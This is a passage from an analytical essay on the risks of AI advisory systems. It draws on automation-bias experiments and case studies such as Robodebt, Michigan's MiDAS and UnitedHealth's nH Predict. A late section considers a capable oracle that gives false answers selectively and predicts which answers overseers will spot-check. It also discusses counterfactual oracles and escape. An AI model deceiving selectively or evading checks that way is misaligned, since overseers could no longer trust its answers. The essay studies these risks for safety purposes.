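The simplest remedies are to warn people, remind them to check, or add a second person. Skitka tested all three with 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Participants given the usual instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the system's six wrong instructions. Training that explained automation bias reduced this to 2.59. Adding a second crew member or putting the word "verify" beside each instruction made no difference. None of the measures reduced errors of omission, which makes sense for the reminder because it appeared only when there was an alert.

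Explanations seem more promising, since they give the reader something to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no advice. A plain diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but either of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

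Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors. Their data show this only in comparison with the list of diagnoses, not with the plain diagnosis. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the list's first suggestion 80% of the time, the step-by-step reasoning 30.4% of the time and the plain diagnosis 30.6% of the time. Reasoning may have helped partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned (80% of cases compared with 75%). The radiologists also followed correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning behind them was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%), which suggests that many did not check it closely.

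Other evidence on explanations is also discouraging. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In Chanda's study, citations helped when CORA was right. Physicians who had been wrong switched to its correct answer 77% of the time when they thought a source supported it, and 34% otherwise. But when CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right kept 23 of 25 answers if no source seemed to support CORA, and only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have rated a source as supportive because they already found CORA's answer convincing.

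Every physician in Chanda's study answered before seeing the advice, and they still gave up 17 correct answers. Because no group saw the advice first, the study cannot show whether answering first reduced the damage. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice improved diagnosis both as a first opinion and as a second one. Answering first also has a drawback, because according to research that Spitzer and colleagues cite, suggestions do little good once doctors have formed a hypothesis. A hospital may still want to record first answers, since without them it cannot tell how often the advice made a doctor's answer worse.

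Displaying uncertainty has produced some of the best results so far. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

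This is a useful gain, and a specific warning is much easier to act on than a general instruction to be careful. But the researchers had planted the errors, so the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. Real errors often come from flaws that many models share, such as reliance on an outdated web page, and the light might then be green. A reader who has learned to trust the light could be even less likely to notice the error.

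### Answers beyond the reader's competence

Most of these experiments tested readers who could in principle have worked out the right answer, which an oracle's readers often could not do. Two findings suggest that overtrust is worse in that situation. Inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled in Dratsch's experiment, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify.

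Review also becomes less useful as the adviser improves. Suppose the adviser is right with probability a. The reader rejects a share d of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, and after rejecting an answer has a chance h of finding the right one. Review then changes overall accuracy by

(1 − a)dh − af(1 − h).

If a reader catches half of the wrong answers and is right half of the time after rejecting an answer, d and h are both 0.5. When the adviser is right 80% of the time, review by this reader improves accuracy as long as they reject fewer than one in eight right answers. When the adviser is right 99% of the time, the limit is about one in 200. Few readers in these experiments came close to that limit. On difficult questions, d and h would also be lower, which would make the limit even stricter.

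This calculation counts every error equally, but a hospital might accept some loss of accuracy to prevent a rare disaster. It could then give the reviewer a narrower job than judging whether the answer is right. A pharmacist who could not choose a treatment for lung cancer could still have rejected Watson's advice for the bleeding patient by reading the drug's label. Similarly, people who cannot judge an oracle's plan for a new drug could insist on a small trial first, or refuse any plan whose effects they could not reverse. They could also ask for answers in a form a machine can check, where the subject allows.

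An organisation can also test its reviewers by occasionally planting answers it knows to be wrong, much as the researchers did in Pakistan. The share that reviewers catch estimates d. But someone has to know that the planted answers are wrong, so the test covers only questions that people can already answer. It could also overestimate d if the planted errors were easier to spot than the oracle's own.

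## When advice becomes the decision

A reviewer who spots a wrong answer must also be free to reject it. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had that freedom, although they needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate a call labelled "mandatory screen-in". If the county had fired workers for declining, the same scores would no longer have been advice.

A system's output seems to count as advice only if someone can refuse it, has the means to judge it, and faces no penalty for refusing. A car's route planner meets all three conditions, since the driver can see the road and is free to take another one.

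People need both the information to judge advice and the freedom to refuse it, and some systems provide only one. A nurse may be free to silence an alarm but unable to judge it because she doesn't know what set it off. A doctor may see from a patient's notes that an alarm is wrong, yet follow it because the hospital counts overrides in annual reviews. Doctors could ignore Practice Fusion's opioid alert without penalty, but they couldn't judge it properly because they didn't know a drug company had paid for it.

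### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department had long compared the income people reported while on benefits with their tax records. A mismatch used to be a reason for staff to investigate, for example by asking an employer for payslips. In 2015 the department began turning mismatches into debts automatically, under the scheme that became known as Robodebt.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) describes how the department took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight. If this differed from what the person had reported and suggested an overpayment, the department asked for an explanation. Anyone who didn't supply enough information then owed a debt, which the department could recover from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

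Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The year's earnings are 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 (the real rules were more complicated). Someone with an income of A$1,000 would qualify for only A$50, so the calculation produces an overpayment of

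13 × (A$500 − A$50) = A$5,850.

The person actually owes nothing. A second person claims the same benefit for the same six months but earns A$1,000 a fortnight all year and hides it.

| | Lost the job at mid-year | Worked all year and hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the year in tax records | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Income reported while on benefits | A$0 | A$0 |
| Income assumed for each fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
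| Actual income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Debt calculated | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Debt actually owed | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The department's data on these two people are identical, so no formula applied to those data could tell them apart. A few payslips would, but Robodebt moved the job of finding payslips from staff to the person who received the notice, even for benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

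Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Many people on benefits don't have steady earnings, explains Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the data for the royal commission into the scheme, in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Students are especially unlikely to have them, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017 but, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, found it hard to believe the government was really doing it.

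According to the royal commission, which Beach quotes, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that the law required actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply with it. In February 2015 ministers received a minute noting the department's advice that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Robodebt was to provide most of the savings in a package the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

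The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of it. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, but the government kept it until November 2019. When the commission reported in 2023, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quoted its finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

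The government had settled a class action for about A$112 million in 2021. The commission later published documents that supported a new claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement with a further A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young). Beach noted many documented deaths connected to the debts, and people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death can also claim.

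Robodebt shows that the three conditions are not enough. The recipient of a notice could dispute it and generally knew more than the department about when they had worked, so on paper someone could refuse the output and had some means to judge it. But a person who did nothing, perhaps because the letter went to an old address, ended up with a debt. Advice has no effect if everyone ignores it, so a fourth condition is needed: nothing happens until someone chooses to act on the output. A mismatch met this condition when it only prompted staff to investigate, but not once an unanswered letter became a debt.

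### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, a $47 million system called MiDAS began deciding unemployment insurance fraud cases in Michigan by itself. The state had been short of money since the 2008 financial crisis. Its unemployment rate had peaked at 15.3%, and its Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

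Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* adds that this rate applied to findings no human had reviewed, and that the state had by then confirmed more than 20,000 false findings.

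The positive predictive value of these findings was therefore 7%, or about one real case in 14. According to the Michigan Attorney General (2022), the state took people's pay, tax refunds and other assets without due process. It could instead have used MiDAS to prompt a second look, as a hospital can with an alarm that is often false. Having an investigator check every flag might or might not have justified the cost, but the people wrongly flagged would have had little to fear.

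Claimants sued in 2015. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they were entitled to compensation, and the attorney general agreed to settle the case for $20 million. Michigan Public (2022) reported that not everyone wrongly accused would qualify. Under an earlier settlement, a lawyer named Blanchard expected more than 35,000 people to have their fraud findings reversed (InsuranceNewsNet). Divided equally among just those people, the $20 million would have come to less than $600 each.

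### A forecast of recovery

Australia and Michigan never claimed that their systems only advised staff. The dispute over nH Predict is harder to judge because UnitedHealth, the insurer that owns the software, denies that it decides anything.

nH Predict estimates how much care an older patient will need after leaving hospital. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and their families describe how it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then predicts a length of stay and a discharge date. Such a forecast has obvious uses as advice. A nursing home could use it to plan its beds, and a family could arrange help at home in time.

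The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the forecast as a limit on what it would pay for. They say the company set a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted days, disciplined or fired staff who departed from the predictions, and refused to show patients and doctors the reports, which it called proprietary. If all this is true, staff risked a penalty for overriding the forecast, and the patients and doctors best placed to judge it could not see it.

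The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who fractured a leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. By the family's account, reported in Potter (2026), *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the central allegations about the target, the discipline and the withheld reports. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes the software's maker, naviHealth, said that the company does not use the tool to make coverage determinations, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The company told The Minnesota Star Tribune that its medical directors make those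 decisions (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

The alleged 1% target is the most damaging detail, and Potter writes that it appeared in naviHealth's internal documents. If managers applied it to each patient, a 20-day forecast would allow a margin of about five hours, which leaves no real room for judgment. An average over hundreds of patients would allow some long stays as long as short ones balanced them, but staff would still have a reason to resist each extra day.

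The best-known figure in the case, a 90% error rate, is the plaintiffs' estimate of the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It may not reflect the error rate for all denials, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but their source covers Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance. Potter cites figures for private Medicare plans as a whole, whose members appealed about 12% of denied requests in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. On those figures, appeals showed that roughly 10% of all denials were wrong. The true error rate could be much higher, because 88% of denials were never appealed.

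A Senate investigation confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). Because UnitedHealth began using the contractor and its software together, we cannot tell how much the forecasts contributed to the increase.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the lawsuit's seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's policy documents stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. The plaintiffs can therefore win these two claims by proving that software made those decisions instead.

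In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians, but not its source code. The company had objected that the request rested on a "faulty premise", and the court left that argument for later. As of September 2026 it had not certified a class, so the case did not yet formally cover other patients. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets 31 December 2026 as the deadline for requesting certification and requires both sides to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) has since asked both sides to propose extensions.

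### Two legal tests

European judges have ruled on a company that claimed only to advise. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that its business partners made the decisions.

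EU data-protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21, 2023), the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to deal with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse consumer loans. The EU court saw a gap in protection if only the lender counted as making the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, though it could, and the lender, which would have to explain its decision, generally did not know how the score was calculated.

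This test is useful because it looks at how people use an output, whatever its maker calls it. But people who usually follow advice may still be able to reject it. A lender that agrees with a score 98% of the time may have checked every application and found the score nearly always right, or it may have checked none. A regulator could find out which by looking at applications where other evidence, such as payslips, contradicted the score. If the lender followed the score in those cases too, the score is determining the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues used roughly this method to show that the Allegheny workers were using their own judgment.

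To be exempt from US medical device rules, clinical software must let a health professional independently review the basis of its recommendations. Under its current guidance, from January 2026, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria for exemption. That seems reasonable, because a doctor can reject a single recommendation as easily as one of five.

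The FDA's approach is weak because it assesses the product and its maker's intentions, while much of what turns advice into a decision depends on the workplace. Potter describes another lawsuit, against the insurer Cigna, whose doctors allegedly used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. A doctor working at that speed would not have time to read an explanation, even if the software displayed a perfect one beside every claim. The FDA's criteria also do not stop a hospital from penalising doctors who override the software.

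### The pressure to remove the human step

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that researchers worried about advanced AI had neglected the difference between tools and agents. An agent works out which action would best achieve its goal and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but displays the result, along with likely consequences and alternatives, and leaves the choice to the user. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans a route but does not drive the car. People could inspect even a very powerful tool's plan before anything happened. Such a tool closely resembles an oracle, and it meets all four conditions for advice as long as the user can follow the explanation.

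The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons. One is economic, because an agent can act at once while a tool has to wait for a person. If a system produces a recommendation every second and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each one, keeping up would take 300 reviewers. A competitor without them would be faster and much cheaper.

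Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose what to look at, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time. For example, the pneumonia records lacked data on asthma patients who were sent home. A system that could try treatments might have filled this gap, but at some risk to those patients.

Gwern's economic argument has held up well, since companies now sell AI agents that write software and operate computers with little supervision. But it doesn't fully explain Robodebt or MiDAS, because neither government had a competitor. Both expected to save or recover money, and for years claimants bore most of the cost of the errors. Courts eventually moved some of that cost back to the governments. Australia has agreed to pay up to about A$660 million in the two settlements, including legal and administrative costs, on top of repaying money it had wrongly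 recovered. An organisation that expected from the start to pay for its errors would have a stronger reason to keep reviewers who catch them, but still little reason to keep reviewers who reject as many right answers as wrong ones.

Utah is openly phasing out physicians' advance approval of AI prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a state-approved pilot, begun in October 2026, in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatment without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review prescriptions only after the AI has issued them, and after that they check a weekly sample. Another company's AI already renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common chronic-condition medications in the state.

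By the four conditions, the AI's output is advice to a physician for the first 100 patients and a decision after that. The patient can still refuse to use the cream, but probably can't judge whether it is the right one. The remaining safeguards are that the AI can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments and that later reviews may catch some errors.

Whether 100 supervised cases are enough depends on how rare the dangerous errors are. If one prescription in 100 were seriously wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 patients would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Over 500 patients it would fall below 1%, provided the physicians recognised the error. For an error that affects one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in 500 cases is still 61%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose side effects are usually mild and stop when the patient stops using them, but if a drug could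 kill one patient in 1,000, there would probably be no deaths among the 500 supervised cases to reveal the danger.

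## Whether the lessons hold for far more capable oracles

Most of the documented failures involve software far weaker than the oracles that safety researchers have in mind. The argument for applying their lessons to such oracles has three premises:

1. In the documented cases, harm came through answers that people or institutions acted on.
2. The causes lay partly in how people had arranged the question, the evidence, the interests involved and the reliance on the answer, and not only in weak models.
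3. People would use an advanced oracle in similar arrangements.

If all three are true, confining an AI to answering questions does not by itself make it safe. An oracle could still be much safer than an agent, or safe enough if its users took other precautions.

### Whether the harm came through answers

This premise is the easiest to accept, although the evidence of harm is thinner than the number of cases suggests. Nobody used the pneumonia network on patients, and the leaked Watson documents did not mention anyone hurt by its advice. Epic's first sepsis model mostly failed to help patients rather than making them worse. The care-management software and Practice Fusion's opioid alert are better examples, because researchers could estimate how the software affected who got extra care and how the alert affected what doctors prescribed.

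The worst documented harm came from Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, neither of which had anything like an agent's abilities. Each did a calculation, and officials had decided in advance to treat the result as a debt or a finding of fraud. An institution could treat an oracle's answers the same way without changing the oracle. The two cases are therefore relevant to oracles as well as agents, even though the systems issued the debts and fraud findings themselves.

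### What a better model repairs

Models have improved so much that it is harder to say how much of the blame belongs to weak models. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system built on language models. The system first decides what to ask about the patient, then which tests to order, and revises its working diagnosis as the results come in (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). It reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

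*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, gives a rough idea of how much the underlying model matters. It used the same 304 cases, and physicians worked on them under the same rules.

| Who diagnosed | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, a later OpenAI model | 78.6% | $7,850 |
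| o3 inside MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,397 |

GPT-4o and o3 were given the same short instructions, so the 29-percentage-point gain came from the better model. Both could also ask for missing information, which the chatbots in Bean's experiment often failed to do when users left out symptoms.

The costs are less reassuring. o3's instructions were to ask questions and order tests until it could make a diagnosis, with no mention of money or discomfort. Its costs were more than two and a half times the physicians'. MAI-DxO has the model play five doctors, one of whom argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help. With this arrangement, o3's costs fell by 69% and its accuracy rose slightly. The model could already diagnose economically, but it needed to be instructed to do so.

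The simulation also removed most of the other causes of failure. Every case had a published diagnosis, so there was no doubt about the question. A second language model with the full case file supplied test results on request, and if the published case didn't include a test, it made up a plausible result. No one stood to profit from a particular diagnosis, and no treatment followed. The study is strong evidence that capability can fix bad diagnosis, but it wasn't designed to test whether a hospital would use the diagnoses well. It also didn't include the specialist teams who might handle such cases. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital, in which researchers will compare the system's assessments with those of physicians.

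### Deployments that went well

The documented failures are a selected group, and some advisory systems seem to have helped patients. One is TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and 38% of the evaluated alerts were for confirmed sepsis. By comparison, 12% of alerted stays involved sepsis in the Michigan test of Epic's first model.

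A larger study of TREWS covered more than 590,000 encounters. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The comparison was not randomised. Clinicians may respond faster on quieter wards, or to patients whose sepsis is more obvious and easier to treat, and either could explain part of the difference.

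TREWS was probably the better model, but it had other advantages too. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* points out that nurses and intensive-care doctors helped design it from the start, while staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's alerts in 2023. The two systems also had different training data, targets and institutional support, so no single factor explains the contrast. At clinicians' request, TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which probably reduced false alarms but delayed some warnings.

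TREWS is not the only success. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies that measured deaths and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used sepsis alerts, with a plausible range of 9% to 29%. Hospitals may change their training and procedures when they introduce an alert, so the software may not account for the whole reduction. A system that works in one place can also be hard to use in another. In *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) describe trouble with the patient group, the inputs and the definition of the outcome when they tried to use an American septic shock score in the Netherlands.

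The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored the images, and two radiologists read the highest-risk ones while one read the rest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, with 44% fewer readings. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. The trial tested one product in one country's screening programme, and it has not shown whether fewer women die. But it does add context to the experiments on overtrust, because radiologists can be easily misled by a tool's misses and still do better overall with the tool if misses are rare enough.

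### One model before and after better support

A study at Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, tests more directly how much the arrangements matter. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit, then shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert but don't have to change their decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits in 15 clinics, where Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

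At first, clinicians who could see the tool's red alerts left them unresolved about as often as colleagues whose software recorded the alerts without displaying them. Penda made the tool faster and changed what triggered an alert. It then had respected colleagues explain the tool, coached clinicians who ignored it and praised those who used it well.

| | First month | Following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
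| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4.3% | 12.7% |
| Visits left with a red alert, clinicians with the tool | 35–40% at the start | 20% |

The reductions in the first month could be due to chance, as could some of the later improvement. But the extra support probably mattered, because unresolved alerts halved while the underlying model remained GPT-4o. Penda also judged a fast response more important than the better reasoning of slower models, since advice that arrives after the clinician has spoken to the patient is hard to use.

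The results imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, so most of those errors remained. The raters judged written records, so some of the improvement may be in note-taking. Patients' own reports did not differ significantly. After eight days, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. About 60% of patients did not respond. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

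Penda's way of encouraging clinicians also risks penalizing them for correctly ignoring an alert. Penda showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their colleagues. But the raters found a treatment error in only 68% of the visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, so in the other 32% the clinician may have been right to ignore it. The raters also found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green. These figures are rough because the raters often disagreed with one another.

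These deployments make it unlikely that advisory software is usually harmful. They also support the second premise, because the same model did more good after Penda changed how clinicians used it.

### Who would use an oracle

Some proposals for oracles assume a small group of trained people who ask narrow questions. Such a group could agree on the question in advance, keep out anyone who stood to profit from the answer, and take months to check the result. Breast screening in the MASAI trial had some of these features, with one question, specialist readers and fixed rules about who read which image. An oracle used this way would avoid many of the documented failures, so the third premise is weakest in this case.

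But people may not keep using an oracle that way. Training a very capable model is expensive, and selling its answers to hospitals, governments and the public is an obvious way to recover the cost. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI released its flattering update. Relying on a small group of experts is no guarantee against failure either, since one or two specialists per type of cancer supplied Watson's recommendations. The premise is therefore fairly likely to hold for an oracle that many people can use, and much less likely to hold for one that stays in a laboratory under strict rules.

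### Answers that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes use an answer without trusting whoever produced it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

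A proof written as code in a formal language spells out each step, and a checking program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. If a sign error made a step invalid, the program would reject the proof, regardless of how the model found the argument or whether it had a hidden goal. A mathematician still has to read a proof written only in ordinary prose, and can miss errors.

Even after a computer has checked a proof, people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. If somebody leaves out a condition, the computer may verify a theorem that nobody wanted, much as Epic's model could predict bills for sepsis rather than sepsis itself. An oracle could also mislead by choosing which true results to report. But these are much smaller problems than having to trust the whole answer.

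Most of the practical questions in the documented cases cannot be checked this way. Formal rules cannot settle whether a patient is developing sepsis, whether a child is safe at home or how long a 91-year-old will need to recover from a broken leg. The answers depend on facts about the world that a checking program does not have.

Some of these questions can be checked more slowly. A voter can call the county about a deadline, and payslips can settle a disputed debt. A trial can test a drug, but it may take years and exposes some patients to the risk. Once doctors withdraw life support from a coma patient, no one can find out whether the forecast was right. No check can settle a trade-off such as how freely to give antibiotics.

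### Errors that a system could choose

A far more capable oracle with goals of its own could also be dangerous in a way the documented systems were not. It could answer truthfully except when a false answer served its goals and nobody was likely to check. Epic's model did not choose which patients to miss, and the goal of selling opioids came from the people who designed Practice Fusion's alert.

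Suppose an oracle gives 10,000 answers a year and its users carefully check a random 5% of them. If 100 answers are wrong by accident, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

If the oracle gives only one false answer, on a question where it matters most, the chance of catching it is 5%. If the oracle can predict which answers people will check, the chance is close to zero. A long record of accuracy is a good reason to trust a system whose errors are accidental, but it is weak evidence that the next important answer will be true if the system gives false answers selectively.

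Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, argue that safety researchers should test their theories against real incidents. Two of their examples are fatal car crashes in which people didn't use a safeguard that technically worked. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Arizona while its operator was distracted by a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a 2016 crash in Florida, a Tesla driver could have overridden Autopilot but was relying on it too heavily to react.

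Raji and Dobbe conclude that a theory of safety built around the designer's intentions will miss mistakes in engineering practice and the influence of everyone else involved. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) similarly argues for recording failures, as aviation does, so that companies stop repeating them. McGregor's AI Incident Database had archived more than 1,000 reports by 2020.

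One could argue that we can learn little about strategic systems from the mistakes of incompetent ones. Investigators can learn from aeroplane crashes because next year's aeroplane closely resembles this year's, and no aeroplane adapts to what they look for. Armstrong and O'Rorke designed their oracles assuming the system was arbitrarily intelligent and would benefit from escaping, so the history of sepsis alarms would not have helped them much. A long record of accidental errors could even mislead people into thinking that random spot checks are enough.

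This reply is right about the system's behaviour but not about the people around it. A counterfactual oracle works only if its operators keep leaving some answers unread, including ones they badly want to see. Spot checks work only if someone carries them out year after year. Uber's managers had a simpler task and neglected it. Past incidents are therefore useful evidence about whether people will maintain the safeguards against a strategic oracle, but almost no evidence about whether an oracle would develop goals or how well it could hide them. Addressing those questions requires experiments on capable models, or designs meant to prevent hidden goals from forming, such as LawZero's Scientist AI predictor.

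### What more capability does to each cause

Badly specified questions should become less common, because a capable oracle could point out a poor proxy or an ambiguous definition. But o3's spending on tests suggests that a better model can spend more money following an incomplete instruction. Some badly specified questions would also remain, because people would still disagree about what they want.

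A more capable system can better fill gaps in its evidence when the missing facts are already recorded somewhere. Raji and Dobbe describe another Watson project, at a cancer centre in Houston, which could not adapt when regulators approved a new drug on results from only 55 patients, four of them with lung cancer. A current language model could read about the approval and take it into account. A more capable oracle could also notice that intensive care had distorted the pneumonia records, but it could at best use other evidence to estimate how patients would have fared without that care, or propose a safe way to find out.

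Greater capability doesn't change who pays for advice, and it makes advice shaped by someone's interest more dangerous. Practice Fusion had to show much the same menu to every doctor, but an oracle could tailor a sales pitch to each reader and support it with facts. A more capable model may also be better at working out what its users want to hear. Developers can train against flattery, and a better model may make that easier, but a company that earns more from flattered users has less reason to try.

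Predictions that change their own outcome would probably become more common, because people act more readily on forecasts they trust. A capable oracle could account for its readers' reactions, but it may still have several self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from, as with Heitzig's start-up.

Overtrust would get worse, but the total harm from it might still fall. Suppose an adviser is right 80% of the time and readers catch half of its errors. They then accept a wrong answer in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of cases. If a better adviser is right 99% of the time, but its readers trust it so much that they catch only one error in ten, they accept a wrong answer in 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9% of cases, about one-eleventh as often. The argument fails if the remaining errors are much more serious, or if the oracle chooses them rather than making them by accident.

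Organisations would also be more likely to act on a far more capable oracle's advice without review. Review adds less as an adviser improves but costs as much as before, so an organisation has more reason to remove its reviewers. That may be sensible for routine decisions. But the organisation could then use good results on routine cases to justify removing reviewers from rare and irreversible ones, where good average performance gives little assurance.

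### Oracles compared with agents

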